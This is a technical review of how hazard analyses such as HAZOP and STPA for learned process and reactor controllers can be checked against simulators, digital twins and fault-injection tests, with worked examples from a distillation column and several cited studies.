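# Validating hazard analyses of learned plant controllers with simulation and operating experience

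## Hazard analysis of a learned controller and the three claims to be checked

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers carry one out before a system goes into service, and often again while it runs. In a refinery, chemical works or power station, much of the search concerns control, because a valve that opens at the wrong moment can do as much damage as a pipe that bursts. The analysis produces a list of actions and events that could cause harm, with the circumstances in which each would do so. Plant owners use these lists to decide which interlocks, alarms and operator training to buy, so they need to know whether the listed hazards are real and whether any are missing.

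Both are harder to establish for a learned controller. Engineers write the rule that a conventional controller follows, whereas a training procedure fits a learned controller's rule to plant data or simulated experience. The learned rule is often a neural network, a large set of numbers used to compute a command from sensor readings.

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a learned controller adjusts the steam valve on a distillation column once a minute. The column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, and a water-cooled condenser at the top turns the rising vapour back into liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as product and the rest runs back down the column. In training, the controller was rewarded for making pure product with little steam. If the condenser loses its cooling water, vapour keeps reaching the top but no longer condenses, so the pressure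 climbs. Adding steam produces more vapour and makes the pressure climb faster. "Raises steam while condenser cooling is lost" is therefore an obvious candidate for the list, with overpressure as the resulting harm.

### How HAZOP and STPA produce the list

The process industries commonly use the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. In the procedure described by Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, a team of three to eight people divides the plant into nodes, mostly pipe sections and vessels, and sets out the design intent of each node, meaning what the designers want to happen there. The team then applies seven guide words (no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than) to parameters of that intent, such as flow, pressure or composition. Combining a guide word with a parameter gives a deviation, such as "no flow" in the column's cooling-water line. The team asks what could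 cause the deviation (a tripped pump, a closed valve), what would follow (overpressure) and which safeguards protect against it (a relief valve, a high-pressure trip), and records the sequence as a scenario. It analyses "more flow" in the steam line the same way, with the controller as one of several possible causes.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from how a plant is controlled rather than from its pipes and vessels. Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out its four steps in the STPA handbook. Analysts first name the losses that stakeholders want to avoid, such as injury, and the hazards that could cause them. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the surroundings. In the column, the hazard is a pressure above what the vessel can withstand. The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of what controls each process and the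 commands and feedback involved. The column's diagram would show an operator above the learned controller and the controller above the steam valve. Because the diagram describes functions and can't be run as a simulation, STPA by itself yields reasoned predictions about behaviour but no observations of it.

In the step after that, analysts take each control action in the diagram and ask when it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas recognise four ways:

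| How the control action is unsafe | Example for the steam valve |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | Does not cut steam when condenser cooling is lost |
| The controller gives it | Raises steam while condenser cooling is lost |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | Cuts steam several minutes after cooling is lost |
| The controller stops it too soon or applies it too long | Stops holding steam down before cooling has returned |

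Each such entry is an unsafe control action, and a well-formed one has five parts: the controller, the way the action is unsafe, the action, the context and the hazard that may result. The context matters most, because raising steam is an ordinary part of running a column and becomes dangerous only when cooling is lost.

In the last step, analysts identify loss scenarios, which describe how each unsafe control action could come about or how a safe command could fail to take effect. For the column, a sensor might report normal cooling-water flow after the pump has stopped, or the valve might stick open when the controller orders less steam. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, treat writing safety requirements as a further step.

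Two conventions of STPA affect any later attempt to check its results. First, an unsafe control action need not cause the hazard every time, because the method considers worst cases. Second, a safeguard does not remove an entry from the list of unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's automatic brake that fails to act on landing. The failure stays on the list even though the pilots can brake by hand, because in the worst case the manual system will not work either. For the same reason, the steam entry stays on the column's list however good the relief valve is.

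### Why a specification does not settle what a learned controller does

An engineer writing a conventional controller for the column could include the line "if cooling-water flow falls below this value, close the steam valve". A reviewer can check whether that line is present and covers the case. Leveson and Thomas assume a written algorithm of this kind in the handbook's account of loss scenarios. They list several causes of unsafe behaviour, including a faulty implementation of the specified control algorithm, a specified algorithm that is itself flawed, and one that becomes inadequate as conditions change. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), attributes most losses involving software to errors in the requirements, where the program does what its developers intended but the intention was wrong for the plant. Even then, the intention is written down and reviewers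 can examine it.

Training leaves no equivalent document. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train a controller, the training program repeatedly gives the controller a state of the plant, receives an action, and returns a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many trials, the program adjusts the network to increase the total reward. The finished rule is called a policy. Anyone with the network can enter a set of sensor readings and calculate the valve movement that follows, but there is no statement, in terms an engineer would recognise, of which plant conditions lead to which movements. The reward function and the training scenarios are written down, but they record what training favoured and do not determine what the network will do in a situation that training never produced.

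The column's controller could learn an unsafe rule that nobody wrote. Suppose it has no reading of cooling-water flow. During training, a drop in the flow of liquid leaving the condenser nearly always meant that the column was boiling too little, and adding steam corrected the problem. Loss of cooling also reduces this flow. A pressure reading could distinguish the two situations, but if the training runs included no cooling failures, a network lost no reward by not using it. Such a network may well raise steam when cooling fails. Another training run on the same data could, by luck, produce a network that responds correctly to pressure, yet the documents for the two controllers would be identical.

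Qi and colleagues argue that the root cause of a machine-learning component's failure can lie in the data, the training process or the network's architecture, and that records of failures in operation cannot fully reveal it. An analysis that treats the controller as one sealed box can list a hazard such as "raises steam while condenser cooling is lost", but it explains little about why the controller would do this, and therefore about how likely this particular network is to do it.

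### Three claims

People who say that someone has "validated" a hazard analysis may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them differs.

The hazard claim is that the listed action is dangerous in its context, in this case that adding steam without cooling can raise the column's pressure above its limit. This claim is about the plant, so it would be equally true or false if a human operator moved the valve.

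The behaviour claim is that this controller takes the action under stated conditions. It applies to one version of the network, with given sensors, load and starting state, and retraining can change whether it is true.

The completeness claim is that no significant hazard is missing from the list.

An engineer can check the hazard claim with a heat balance, or by forcing the steam valve open and stopping the cooling water in a simulator. The claim could be false if the steam is only slightly hotter than the boiling liquid, because rising pressure would then raise the boiling point until hardly any heat flows in, and the pressure could level off below the limit. Under the worst-case convention, the claim assumes that the relief valve fails, so a run in which the valve opens and the pressure stays safe does not refute it. Whoever runs the test therefore has to state which safeguards were working.

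Testing the behaviour claim requires a closed loop, in which the controller's commands change the plant and the plant's measurements return to the controller. The tester cuts the cooling and watches the valve. One run in which the controller raises steam confirms the claim, at least for the simulated plant; how well the result applies to the real plant depends on the simulator. A run in which the controller cuts steam is much weaker evidence against the claim, because it shows only that the network behaved well from that starting state, and the next state may differ in load, feed or thermometer drift. Whether the action is dangerous is also independent of whether this controller takes it. If the action is dangerous but this controller never takes it, the entry still belongs on the list as a constraint that the next version of the network must meet.

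In both cases the tester starts from an entry that names the action and the context, so the tester knows what to break and what to watch, and a single clear result can confirm the entry. A test of completeness has no such starting point, because completeness concerns hazards that nobody wrote down. Suppose the column's list has thirty entries and a simulator confirms every one. The result would be the same whether the column had thirty significant hazards or sixty, because each test began from an entry already on the list. One unlisted accident refutes a completeness claim, but no number of confirmed entries can establish it. Unscripted testing, such as applying random disturbances, can reveal a hazard that the analysts missed. This shows that the list was incomplete, but the revised list could be incomplete too.

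Defenders of both methods can partly reply that the search follows a scheme with no gaps. Leveson and Thomas call their four categories of unsafe control action "provably complete", and Primatech similarly claims that HAZOP's standard guide words can generate any conceivable deviation. Even if both claims are true, they concern only the form of an entry. An unsafe command must fall into one of the four categories, but the scheme does not supply the contexts, and it cannot supply a control action that the analysts left out of the diagram. If twenty conditions in and around the column can each be present or absent, there are 2²⁰ contexts, a little over a million, and the four categories give more than four million cells to consider for one valve. No team works through that many, so its members use their experience to choose the contexts that seem to matter. Primatech concedes an equivalent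 limit for HAZOP, where a team that does not fully define the design intent will miss scenarios.

Experience is a weaker guide for a learned controller than for a conventional one. Process engineers know which conditions upset a column, and loss of cooling would be among the first they listed. A neural network may perform badly under quite different conditions, such as a feed composition slightly outside the training data combined with a thermometer that reads two degrees low. Neither would trouble an operator, so engineers are unlikely to list either as a context.

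### What surveys report about adaptation and evidence

In the survey closest to this subject, Qi and colleagues searched for work that combined STPA, or the accident model it is based on, with machine learning or autonomous systems. They collected 144 papers and kept 31. Autonomous road vehicles are the most common subject, well ahead of ships and mobile robots. None of the 31 concerns a process plant, so the findings apply to plant controllers only by analogy.

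Researchers mostly agree that STPA needs adapting. According to the survey's table, 17 of the 31 papers modify it, typically by combining it with another technique such as fault trees or model checking. Most of these changes do not cover the controller's training. Only two papers model the development process as well as operation, although Qi and colleagues hold that many of the causes lie in development.

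Their extension, DeepSTPA, tries to fill the gap by adding control loops for preparing training data or environments, for training and for evaluation, and by breaking the network down into its layers. When applied to an automatic emergency brake for cars that uses reinforcement learning, it produced entries that do not fit into ordinary STPA, including "incomplete reward function design". That entry also applies to the column, where a reward for purity and low steam use does not account for pressure.

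There is little evidence that DeepSTPA finds more of the real hazards. Qi and colleagues compared their analysis with an earlier STPA of emergency braking by other researchers and rated the two against a list of attributes. They judged that their method identifies hazards "comprehensively" and the original "partially", but that theirs takes more time and is more difficult. They reason that analysts can derive more unsafe control actions from a diagram with more control actions. This shows that the list can get longer, but not how many of the added entries are real, and a longer list may still omit an important hazard.

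Long hazard lists have also become easy to produce. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used a large language model to help apply a modified STPA to a web application that recommends hiking trails, and obtained 1,159 hazards, which they merged under human supervision into 50. They add that, outside established safety-critical fields such as autonomous vehicles, existing studies largely only discuss how hazard analysis might apply to machine learning. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) went further, working through three real systems with access to the teams building them. One was a reinforcement-learning insulin injector under development in Canada. The study used these cases to work out how analysts should interpret STPA for AI systems, not to find out whether the resulting entries were true.

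Only four of the 31 papers in Qi and colleagues' table derive test cases from the analysis. This is a rough indicator of how many check their findings, since a paper may derive test cases and never run them, or check its findings some other way. A later and larger review, Chopart (2026), examined 126 studies of STPA in aerospace and found a "widespread absence of substantive validation" of their outputs, along with little attention to methods for managing the overload of scenarios that the analyses generate. The weakness does not seem limited to one industry or technique. *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis*, a study of papers published in *Safety Science* between 2010 and 2019, found no relation between how often researchers considered validation and the industry, the type of model or the stage of the system's life. *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis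 in Safety-Critical Industries*, a thesis that proposes a framework for validating STPA, also notes that the subject has received little explicit attention.

For process plants the published record is smaller still. Some analyses cover conventional controllers, such as *Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods*, which examines the control of molten-steel level in a casting mould at an Algerian plant run by programmable logic controllers. Checked analyses are much harder to find. Leveson, who originated STPA, writes that "very few scientific comparisons" of it with HAZOP exist. The one she rates highest concerns a fertilizer plant with conventional automation, where a HAZOP that generated 436 actions had missed a contributor to a later hydrogen fire. Qi and colleagues' survey includes no process plants and Chopart's covers only aerospace, so neither could contain a checked analysis of a learned plant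 controller. Evidence about such controllers has to come largely from conventional plants and from learned controllers in other settings.

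## Tests in plant simulators and digital twins

A plant simulator solves equations to calculate how the flows, temperatures and pressures in a plant change over time. A tester can stop the cooling water to a simulated column as often as needed, which no plant owner would allow on a real one. A simulator is therefore the natural first place to check an unsafe control action, as long as its equations still describe the plant after the cooling stops.

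### From a list entry to a simulator run

An entry on an STPA list needs some translation before anyone can run it. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016), which deals with conventional software, derives test cases from unsafe control actions with the help of context tables. A context table lists combinations of the conditions on which a control decision depends, such as cooling working or lost and pressure normal or high. An analyst marks the combinations in which an action would be unsafe and turns each into a test. For a controller connected to a plant simulator, the test itself has five steps:

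1. Set the context. The tester brings the simulated plant to steady running at a stated load and then imposes the condition in the entry, here by stopping the cooling water.
2. Force the action or wait for it. For the hazard claim, the tester disconnects the controller and opens the steam valve by hand. For the behaviour claim, the tester leaves it connected and records what it does.
3. Define the hazard as a measurable limit. "Overpressure" becomes a pressure at a named point that must not exceed a stated number of bar. The tester fixes the number before the run, because a near miss is easy to excuse afterwards.
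4. Run with and without the safety trips. A trip is an automatic device that shuts equipment down when a reading passes a set value. Runs with the trip switched on test the protection. Runs with it switched off test the worst case that STPA assumes.
5. Repeat the run with the safe action in the same context. Without this comparison, the tester may blame the controller for damage that the lost cooling would have done anyway.

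Suppose the column normally runs at 1.2 bar, the trip closes the steam valve at 3.0 bar and the vessel can withstand 4.2 bar. In the simulator, pressure rises by 0.1 bar a minute once cooling is lost, or by 0.25 bar a minute if someone also raises the steam. With steam unchanged, the pressure reaches the trip after (3.0 − 1.2) / 0.1 = 18 minutes. With more steam it gets there after 1.8 / 0.25, or about 7 minutes. If the rates stay constant, the full set of forced runs looks like this:

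| Cooling | Steam | Time to the trip at 3.0 bar | Time to the vessel limit, trip switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Raised | Never | Never |
| Lost | Cut | Never | Never |
| Lost | Unchanged | 18 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Lost | Raised | About 7 minutes | 12 minutes |

The first row shows that raising steam is harmless while the condenser works, so the entry should include the context. The last two rows show that the column would exceed its limit even if the controller did nothing, but raising the steam cuts the time an operator has to notice and respond from 30 minutes to 12. The third row also confirms a separate entry, "does not cut steam when condenser cooling is lost". With the trip switched on, the pressure stays at or below 3.0 bar in every row, which suggests that the trip works but does not change the list.

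### How a model can clear a dangerous action

The numbers in the table depend on how the simulator represents the condenser. In many simple process models, the condenser condenses all the vapour that reaches it. Stopping the cooling water in such a model changes only a reading, so the entry in every row would be "never", and the tester would remove a real hazard from the list.

Normal plant data would not reveal the mistake. While the water is flowing, the real condenser also condenses all the vapour, so the good model and the bad one both hold the column at 1.2 bar and match the plant's records equally well. The models differ only after the failure, a period for which the plant has few or no records.

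To guard against this, the tester can first do a run that stops the cooling water without changing the steam valve, then compare the pressure rise with a heat balance calculated by hand. If the pressure does not change, the model lacks the mechanism that makes the action dangerous, and the tester cannot rely on any result about the steam valve. Errors in a model's numbers are often less serious than a missing mechanism. If the rate of 0.25 bar a minute were wrong by 10 percent, the trip would come after 6.5 to 8 minutes instead of 7.2, and the entry would still be valid.

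### A startup controller whose hazards were never run

In *Application of STPA Methodology to Safety Analysis of Operation Automation System*, Kwon, Kim and Koo (2020) analysed the hazards of a learned nuclear controller for which they also had a simulator, a rare combination. Their institute, the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, was developing the system to start up and shut down a pressurised-water reactor, in which water kept under high pressure carries heat from the core. Written rules based on the operating procedures handle most of the startup. A recurrent neural network, which suits data that unfold over time, takes over to form a steam bubble in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the coolant's pressure. Operators handle this stage in different ways. The team built the prototype on a compact nuclear simulator of a plant with three coolant loops.

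Kwon and colleagues do not report testing any of their findings in a simulator, and most of the findings could not be tested that way as written. They named five hazards, including "reactor temperature too high", but worked out unsafe control actions only for the fifth, "AI software failure". The resulting findings include a computer that breaks down without a backup, insufficient testing and insufficient training data. These are weaknesses in the project, and none specifies a command to the plant or a state in which that command would be dangerous. A tester could simulate one or two of the other findings, such as a failed switch from automatic to manual operation, by disabling the network during startup.

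An entry of the kind Leveson and Thomas prescribe would instead read, "The network keeps the pressuriser heaters on while pressure is above the limit for a cold reactor vessel." This specifies what to set, what to watch and which limit to apply. It could presumably have been tested in an afternoon with the Korean prototype and its simulator.

### Pass/fail tests of a learned turbine governor

Ibrahim and Lim (2025), in *A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control*, ran many more simulations but started from disturbance scenarios rather than a hazard list. Their learned controller is a turbine governor for a pressurised-water reactor. It adjusts the turbine's steam valve so that the plant's electrical output follows demand. They trained it by reinforcement learning for 15 million simulated steps. They say their framework turns a controller's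 behaviour into "licensing-grade proof".

The proof consists of fixed limits, which they call gates. In every scenario the controller must:

- spend no time in an unsafe state, meaning fuel above 1,500 °C, a rotor more than 10 percent too fast or a grid frequency outside its accepted band, with a trip at 49 Hz;
- keep a transient severity score, which combines frequency error with wear on the valve, at or below 1.00;
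- keep a load-following index, which scores how closely output tracks demand, at or above 0.90;
- keep rotor overspeed within 5 percent.

One violation disqualifies the controller. Across all scenarios, its composite robustness score must also average at least 0.90, and a measure of the randomness of the policy's actions must stay within a set range.

The eight scenarios each last 600 seconds. They include steady running, a gradual and a sudden rise in demand of 24 MW on a 600 MW output, a sensor-noise case, a drift in plant parameters, a sequence of faults on the load and a combination of these. Ibrahim and Lim compared the learned controller with a conventional PID controller, which responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, and a fuzzy-logic controller, which applies rules to graded categories such as "small positive error". They tuned both with an optimiser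 across many scenarios, so neither was a weak baseline.

In the reported tests, the learned controller passed every gate, while the PID and fuzzy controllers failed in the hardest cases, the fault sequence and the combination. Where all three stayed within limits, the learned controller tracked demand more closely and moved the valve less.

Each controller had one run per scenario, with no randomness. Anyone with the program can reproduce the trace, which helps an auditor, but repeating a run does not show how the controller would behave from a slightly different starting load. Even with a deterministic simulator, how many runs are enough is a statistical question. The training phases also included demand ramps, sensor noise, parameter drift and fault sequences, so most of the tests resembled situations from training. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026), which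 scores another learned reactor controller by how often it violates a simulated reactor's limits, has the same weakness and acknowledges that its 48-hour test runs, though new, come from the same distribution as the training runs.

### What the governor's valve could change

A pass/fail test provides evidence about a controller only if the controller could fail it. The article includes its plant equations, so a reader can trace what the steam valve affects.

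In a real pressurised-water reactor, opening the valve can endanger the core. It draws more steam, which takes more heat from the cooling water. The water then returns to the core cooler, which normally strengthens the chain reaction and raises reactor power. The printed model cannot reproduce this effect for two reasons. It holds the steam side at 270 °C however much steam the turbine takes, and it sets to zero the coefficients through which fuel and coolant temperature affect the reaction. With the valve fully open, the turbine equation gives 882 MW of electricity, but the reactor's heat output does not change.

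With the printed constants and the nominal 1,000 MW of heat, the coolant settles at 270 + 1000/20 = 320 °C and the fuel at 320 + 1000/2 = 820 °C. The drift scenario might alter one of these constants, but moving the valve cannot bring the fuel any closer to 1,500 °C.

The valve also cannot change grid frequency, because the model connects the generator to an infinite bus, an idealised grid too large for one power station to affect. A synchronous generator turns in step with its grid, so rotor speed follows the bus, and the article includes no separate equation for rotor speed.

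| Gate | What determines it in the printed equations | Can the valve cause a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel temperature | Constant reactor power, fixed 270 °C sink | No |
| Grid frequency | The infinite bus | No |
| Rotor speed and overspeed | The infinite bus | No |
| Transient severity | Frequency error, overspeed, valve movement and reversals | Not by itself |
| Load following | Electrical output compared with demand | Yes |

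The severity score gives frequency error a weight of 0.5 and overspeed a weight of 0.1, and the valve affects neither. Valve movement and valve reversals have a weight of 0.2 each, and the formula divides each by its largest possible value. A valve that swung back and forth at full speed for the whole ten minutes would therefore add at most 0.4 to the score, against a limit of 1.00.

The remaining measure, load following, concerns service to the grid and has little to do with reactor safety. Its formula allows an average error of 2.5 MW. After the sudden 24 MW rise, a controller that only moved the valve to its new position would have an average error of less than 0.2 MW over the run, because the turbine's output reaches the new level within seconds.

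The reported results suggest that the simulation did not run the equations as printed, under which the rival controllers could have failed only by tracking demand badly. In a supplementary check at 80 percent power, the median lowest frequency was 58.973 Hz with the learned controller and 58.901 Hz with either rival. On an infinite bus, these figures would be identical. Both are also more than 1 Hz below the nominal 60 Hz, but the only frequency disturbance with printed values is sensor noise of at most 0.005 Hz. The program probably included a frequency response that the article leaves out. Ibrahim and Lim offer the code on request, which could show whether it did.

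The trip setting would have been a weak test even if the frequency response had worked. A 49 Hz limit is tight on a 50 Hz grid, where it is 2 percent below nominal. The same margin on this 60 Hz grid would put the trip at 58.8 Hz. All the reported medians are nearly 10 Hz above the 49 Hz limit, so a controller could perform far worse and still pass.

The reported results are also inconsistent. The learned controller's average robustness score was about 0.95 at full power and about 0.78 at 80 percent, which is below the framework's minimum of 0.90. Yet the article's summary reports a pass on all gates at both levels. Ibrahim and Lim exclude the supplementary runs from their licensing conclusions. This explains why the low score did not count, but it leaves the claim about 80 percent power unsupported. The competing controllers averaged about 0.25 at that level. Since any run without unsafe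 time earns at least 0.40, at least a third of their runs must have included unsafe time. The article nevertheless describes the pass/fail outcomes in the same check as uniform across controllers.

Ibrahim and Lim say that they set the feedback to zero to isolate the controller's behaviour, and they propose to restore it in later work. They also list the infinite bus and the simplified heat model as limitations. The study gives some reason to think that the learned governor follows demand well in one model. It can't show that the governor is safe for the reactor, because no valve movement could have harmed the simulated reactor. An STPA entry such as "opens the steam valve too far while the reactor is at full power" would pass this test for the same reason that the steam entry passed in the column with the unlimited condenser.

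### Robustness to modelling error in a marine reactor

Every simulator is wrong somewhere, so a tester wants to know how much error a controller can tolerate. Montana, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, tried to measure this for a submarine that has lost a coolant pump. The crew could shut the reactor down, or keep it at reduced power and let it cool by natural circulation, in which hot water rises and cold water sinks. The flow then depends on the submarine's angle, which makes the plant hard to control.

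The simulated loop has two legs, each with a heat exchanger and four heaters that stand in for the reactor. The controller reads the vessel's angle and one temperature per leg, including the two previous readings, and switches heaters on or off. Training rewarded it for each heater left on and penalised it when the temperature reached the limit. In the tests, it kept the temperature below the limit from a range of starting temperatures and angles, and brought the temperature back down after an overheated start. When the testers tilted the vessel by 35 degrees and later injected a heat-exchanger fault, the controller turned heaters off.

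To test robustness, Montana and colleagues added errors to the temperature readings, chosen to make the controller's choice of action as uncertain as possible. After the initial transient, a version trained with errors of up to 1 K kept the real temperature within the limit despite errors of up to 4 K, and it degraded more slowly than a version trained without errors.

This test covers a controller that misreads a correct plant, because the equations of the simulated plant stayed the same throughout. It belongs with the tests of corrupted sensors, although Montana and colleagues present it as a test of robustness to modelling error. It does not show how the controller would behave if the real loop circulated more slowly than the simulated one. In the column, adding error to the pressure reading, however large, would not reveal that the model's condenser has unlimited capacity. To test for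 modelling error directly, Montana and colleagues would have to change the simulated physics, such as the pipe friction or heat-exchanger capacity, and run the same controller again.

Another part of the study by Montana and colleagues comes closer to finding a hazard. They fitted a decision tree, a set of if-then rules, to 6,000 of the controller's decisions, and it matched up to 97 percent of them. The analysis showed that the controller turns on all the heaters when the temperatures of the two legs differ greatly. They call this undesirable but arguably not a concern, because the modelled physics prevents such large differences.

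That argument depends on the model's accuracy. In a real loop, a blockage in one leg or a heat exchanger that fails on one side might produce the temperature difference, and turning on all the heaters would then be an unsafe control action. The right response is to add "turns all heaters on while one leg is much hotter than the other" to the hazard list and force that state in a more detailed simulator.

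### Simulation-supported HAZOP

The simulations described so far check existing entries in a hazard analysis. Chemical engineers also use simulation to help write those entries, almost always for plants with conventional control. The motive, according to Wu and Lind (2017) in *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP*, is that when experts define hazards by judgement, the procedure does not ensure that the analysis is complete, and hazards nobody has met before are hard to identify.

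As early as 2006, *Combining HAZOP with dynamic simulation* used models of a semi-batch reactor, which takes in feed while the reaction runs, to find how large a deviation had to be before it could cause a serious accident. *A simulation based engineering method to support HAZOP studies* automates more of the work with a procedure that generates failure scenarios from a predefined set of equipment failures, runs each in a commercial dynamic simulator and ranks them by how strongly the plant responds. The search can cover every failure in the set, but someone still has to include the right failures.

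A HAZOP team can write "lower temperature" without saying how much lower, but a simulation requires a figure, and the result can depend on it. Janošovský, Danko and colleagues (2018) show this with a model of an ammonia plant in *Computer Aided HAZOP Study Implementation Bottlenecks in Chemical Industry*. Cooling the fresh feed towards 210 °C lowered the reactor temperature smoothly and even raised production slightly, so a team that stopped there would have recorded a minor effect. Below 210 °C, the reactor temperature collapsed and the reaction practically stopped. Restoring the feed temperature did not return the simulated reactor to its earlier condition.

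The likely reason is that hot gas leaving the reactor preheats the incoming feed, so a cooler reactor receives cooler feed, which cools it further. Such a plant has more than one stable condition at the same settings, and a small extra disturbance can move it from one to another. A learned controller trained only above 210 °C would have no training data on the collapse or on how to recover from it.

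Janošovský and colleagues' other case concerns errors in the model. They simulated a reactor that must stay between 110 and 125 °C and mapped the combinations of feed temperature and feed ratio that kept it there. When they raised the model's value for the heat released by the reaction by 10 percent, the safe region moved so far that settings that had been safe became completely unsuitable. They conclude that analysts should state the uncertainty of each model parameter and analyse its effect on the safety result. For a test of a learned controller, this means repeating the run at both ends of each parameter's uncertainty range and reporting whether the safety result changes.

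These methods are labour-intensive. *Process Hazard Analysis Based on Modeling and Simulation Tools* compared a simulation-based analysis with a HAZOP by a team of experts. According to a referee's published report, it concluded that simulation takes a great deal of time and is worthwhile mainly where the plant's dynamic behaviour in critical situations is hard to foresee. *Taking safety to the next level*, a 2016 article in the trade magazine Hydrocarbon Engineering, likewise recommended simulation as a supplement to HAZOP, because engineers lack the data to model many processes accurately, "particularly in emergency situations".

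### How engineers validate a simulator

Engineers validate a simulator by comparing its output with evidence from other sources. Researchers who develop learned controllers often leave this step to others. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026), which trains a controller for the magnetic coils of a fusion device, assumes that its simulator is verified. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a learned reactor-control model in KOMODO, an open-source reactor simulator. Anyone can inspect KOMODO's code, but showing that it is accurate for a particular plant and accident still requires separate evidence.

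The most formal practice is for full-scope simulators of nuclear plants, which reproduce the whole plant and its control room for training operators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates the accuracy of these simulators because it examines operators on them. NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training* (2022), a draft guide that is not an official position, restates the legal definition of performance testing. Staff compare the simulator with the actual or predicted performance of a particular plant, called the reference plant. The simulator must show the expected response to normal operation, disturbances and accidents "to which the simulator has been designed to respond".

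The American Nuclear Society's clarification of the industry standard requires staff to test the simulated reactor core in every fuel cycle and show that it replicates the real unit's response, but lets each facility choose the method. A US federal regulation (eCFR) requires core models that match the plant's most recent fuel load when trainees use a simulator to gain the control experience needed for a licence.

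There is less evidence for checking a simulator the further the simulated plant moves from normal running. Plants record start-ups, load changes and ordinary trips in detail, so staff can check simulations of these events against real data. Hardly any plant has a record of a severe accident, let alone of a particular valve opening during one. For such states, staff have to compare the simulator with predicted performance, which usually comes from another computer model. If both models omit the same mechanism, the comparison will not reveal the error.

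The purpose of the simulator also limits the testing. ANSI's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2018), the current edition of the standard, sets requirements for those two uses. NRC staff have explained that scenario-based testing applies to scenarios that trainers have developed and need to check before using them. These scenarios will not include an unsafe control action that no trainer has thought of. Testing has had gaps even within that scope. After meetings with the industry in 2003 and 2004, NRC staff named insufficient test scope and fidelity criteria among the main problems with scenario-based testing.

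Training simulators have also been judged by what a human operator would notice. An early version of the standard in NRC files required responses realistic enough, within set performance criteria, that an operator would not observe a difference in the control room's indications. A neural network receives the underlying numerical values, perhaps many times a second, and may respond to a small offset or an unusually smooth signal that no operator would notice. A simulator good enough to train people might therefore give misleading results when used to test a learned controller, even in states that the plant enters every week.

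Engineers can still use training simulators for hazard analysis if they check what each one represents. *Dynamic simulation for process hazard analysis* (2024) used the operator training simulator of a working catalytic cracking complex, the part of a refinery that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, to study equipment failures and the protection against them. Before interpreting the results, specialists in operations, process engineering, safety and simulation examine what the model can and cannot reproduce. The complex has conventional control, not a learned controller, but the same check would catch the column's unlimited condenser, because a process engineer would ask how the model treats loss of cooling.

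### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model of one particular plant that is updated with live data from that plant. Authors often use the term more loosely. Ibrahim and Lim call their simulation a digital model because it has no data link to a real plant, although the word "twin" still appears in some of their diagrams and procedures.

Tools exist for testing learned controllers in richer environments. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes a nuclear environment that combines a digital twin with an interface for reinforcement learning, and it cites a testbed in which cybersecurity researchers connected real control hardware to a full-scope simulator. It is much harder to find published cases in which someone tested a learned controller's hazard list on a full-scope simulator or on a twin with live data.

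A live link would correct some of the errors described above. As deposits build up in the column's condenser, it transfers heat less well, and a twin can track this by adjusting its estimate of heat transfer until the simulated pressure matches the measured one. Tests on the twin then start from the column's present condition rather than its design drawings. This helps most with the behaviour claim, which depends on the starting state.

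However, the live data come only from states that the plant visits. After a year of normal running, the twin would have an excellent estimate of the condenser's performance with cooling water flowing, but no data on what happens when the flow stops. Operators could fill part of this gap by reducing the flow slightly during a planned shutdown and checking whether the twin predicts the rise in pressure. If it doesn't, they should not trust its predictions for a complete loss of flow.

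## Fault injection and perturbation tests

The failures that a hazard analysis describes are rare, so testers who want to observe one usually have to cause it. Fault injection means deliberately corrupting a signal, component or command and recording how the system responds. Perturbation testing also includes changes that are not faults, such as stronger wind or a different feed. Engineers do most of this testing in simulation.

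### Where the fault goes in

To test the column's entry "raises steam while condenser cooling is lost", the tester can interfere at the controller's output or at its inputs. Forcing the steam valve open bypasses the network and, as in the earlier simulator runs, tests only whether the action is dangerous. Corrupting a sensor reading leaves the network in charge of the valve, so the run shows whether this network takes the action when it has false information. Faults can also go in at other points:

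| Where the tester interferes | Example in the column | What the run can show |
|---|---|---|
| Command to the valve | Steam valve forced open after cooling stops | Whether the action is dangerous |
| Reading sent to the controller | Pressure reading frozen at 1.2 bar | Whether this network takes the action when misled |
| The valve itself | Valve sticks open when the controller orders less steam | Whether harm follows when a safe command has no effect |
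| Plant or surroundings | Cooling water stops, all sensors work | Whether this network copes when its readings are correct |
| Inside the controller | One stored number in the network changes | Whether a computer fault can produce the action |

An ordinary HAZOP has no equivalent to tests that inject faults inside the controller. *FRL-FI* (2022) injected faults into a learned navigation network's stored weights before a run and into its intermediate values during one. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (Slooff, Etim and colleagues, 2026) found that a single corrupted value inside a learned traffic-light controller could greatly increase vehicles' waiting time.

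Suppose the column has a better network than the one described earlier, one that takes pressure as an input and cuts steam when cooling fails. To find out what input corruption adds, the tester freezes the pressure reading at its normal 1.2 bar and then stops the cooling water. The network now receives readings of low flow from the condenser at normal pressure. In training, that combination meant too little boiling, so the network raises steam. As in the forced runs, the real pressure passes the trip setting after about 7 minutes.

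If the trip has its own pressure sensor, it then closes the steam valve. If it shares the frozen sensor, it never acts, and the vessel reaches its limit after 12 minutes while the operator's screen still shows 1.2 bar. Forcing the valve open would not have revealed the shared sensor, because the sensor would have been working normally.

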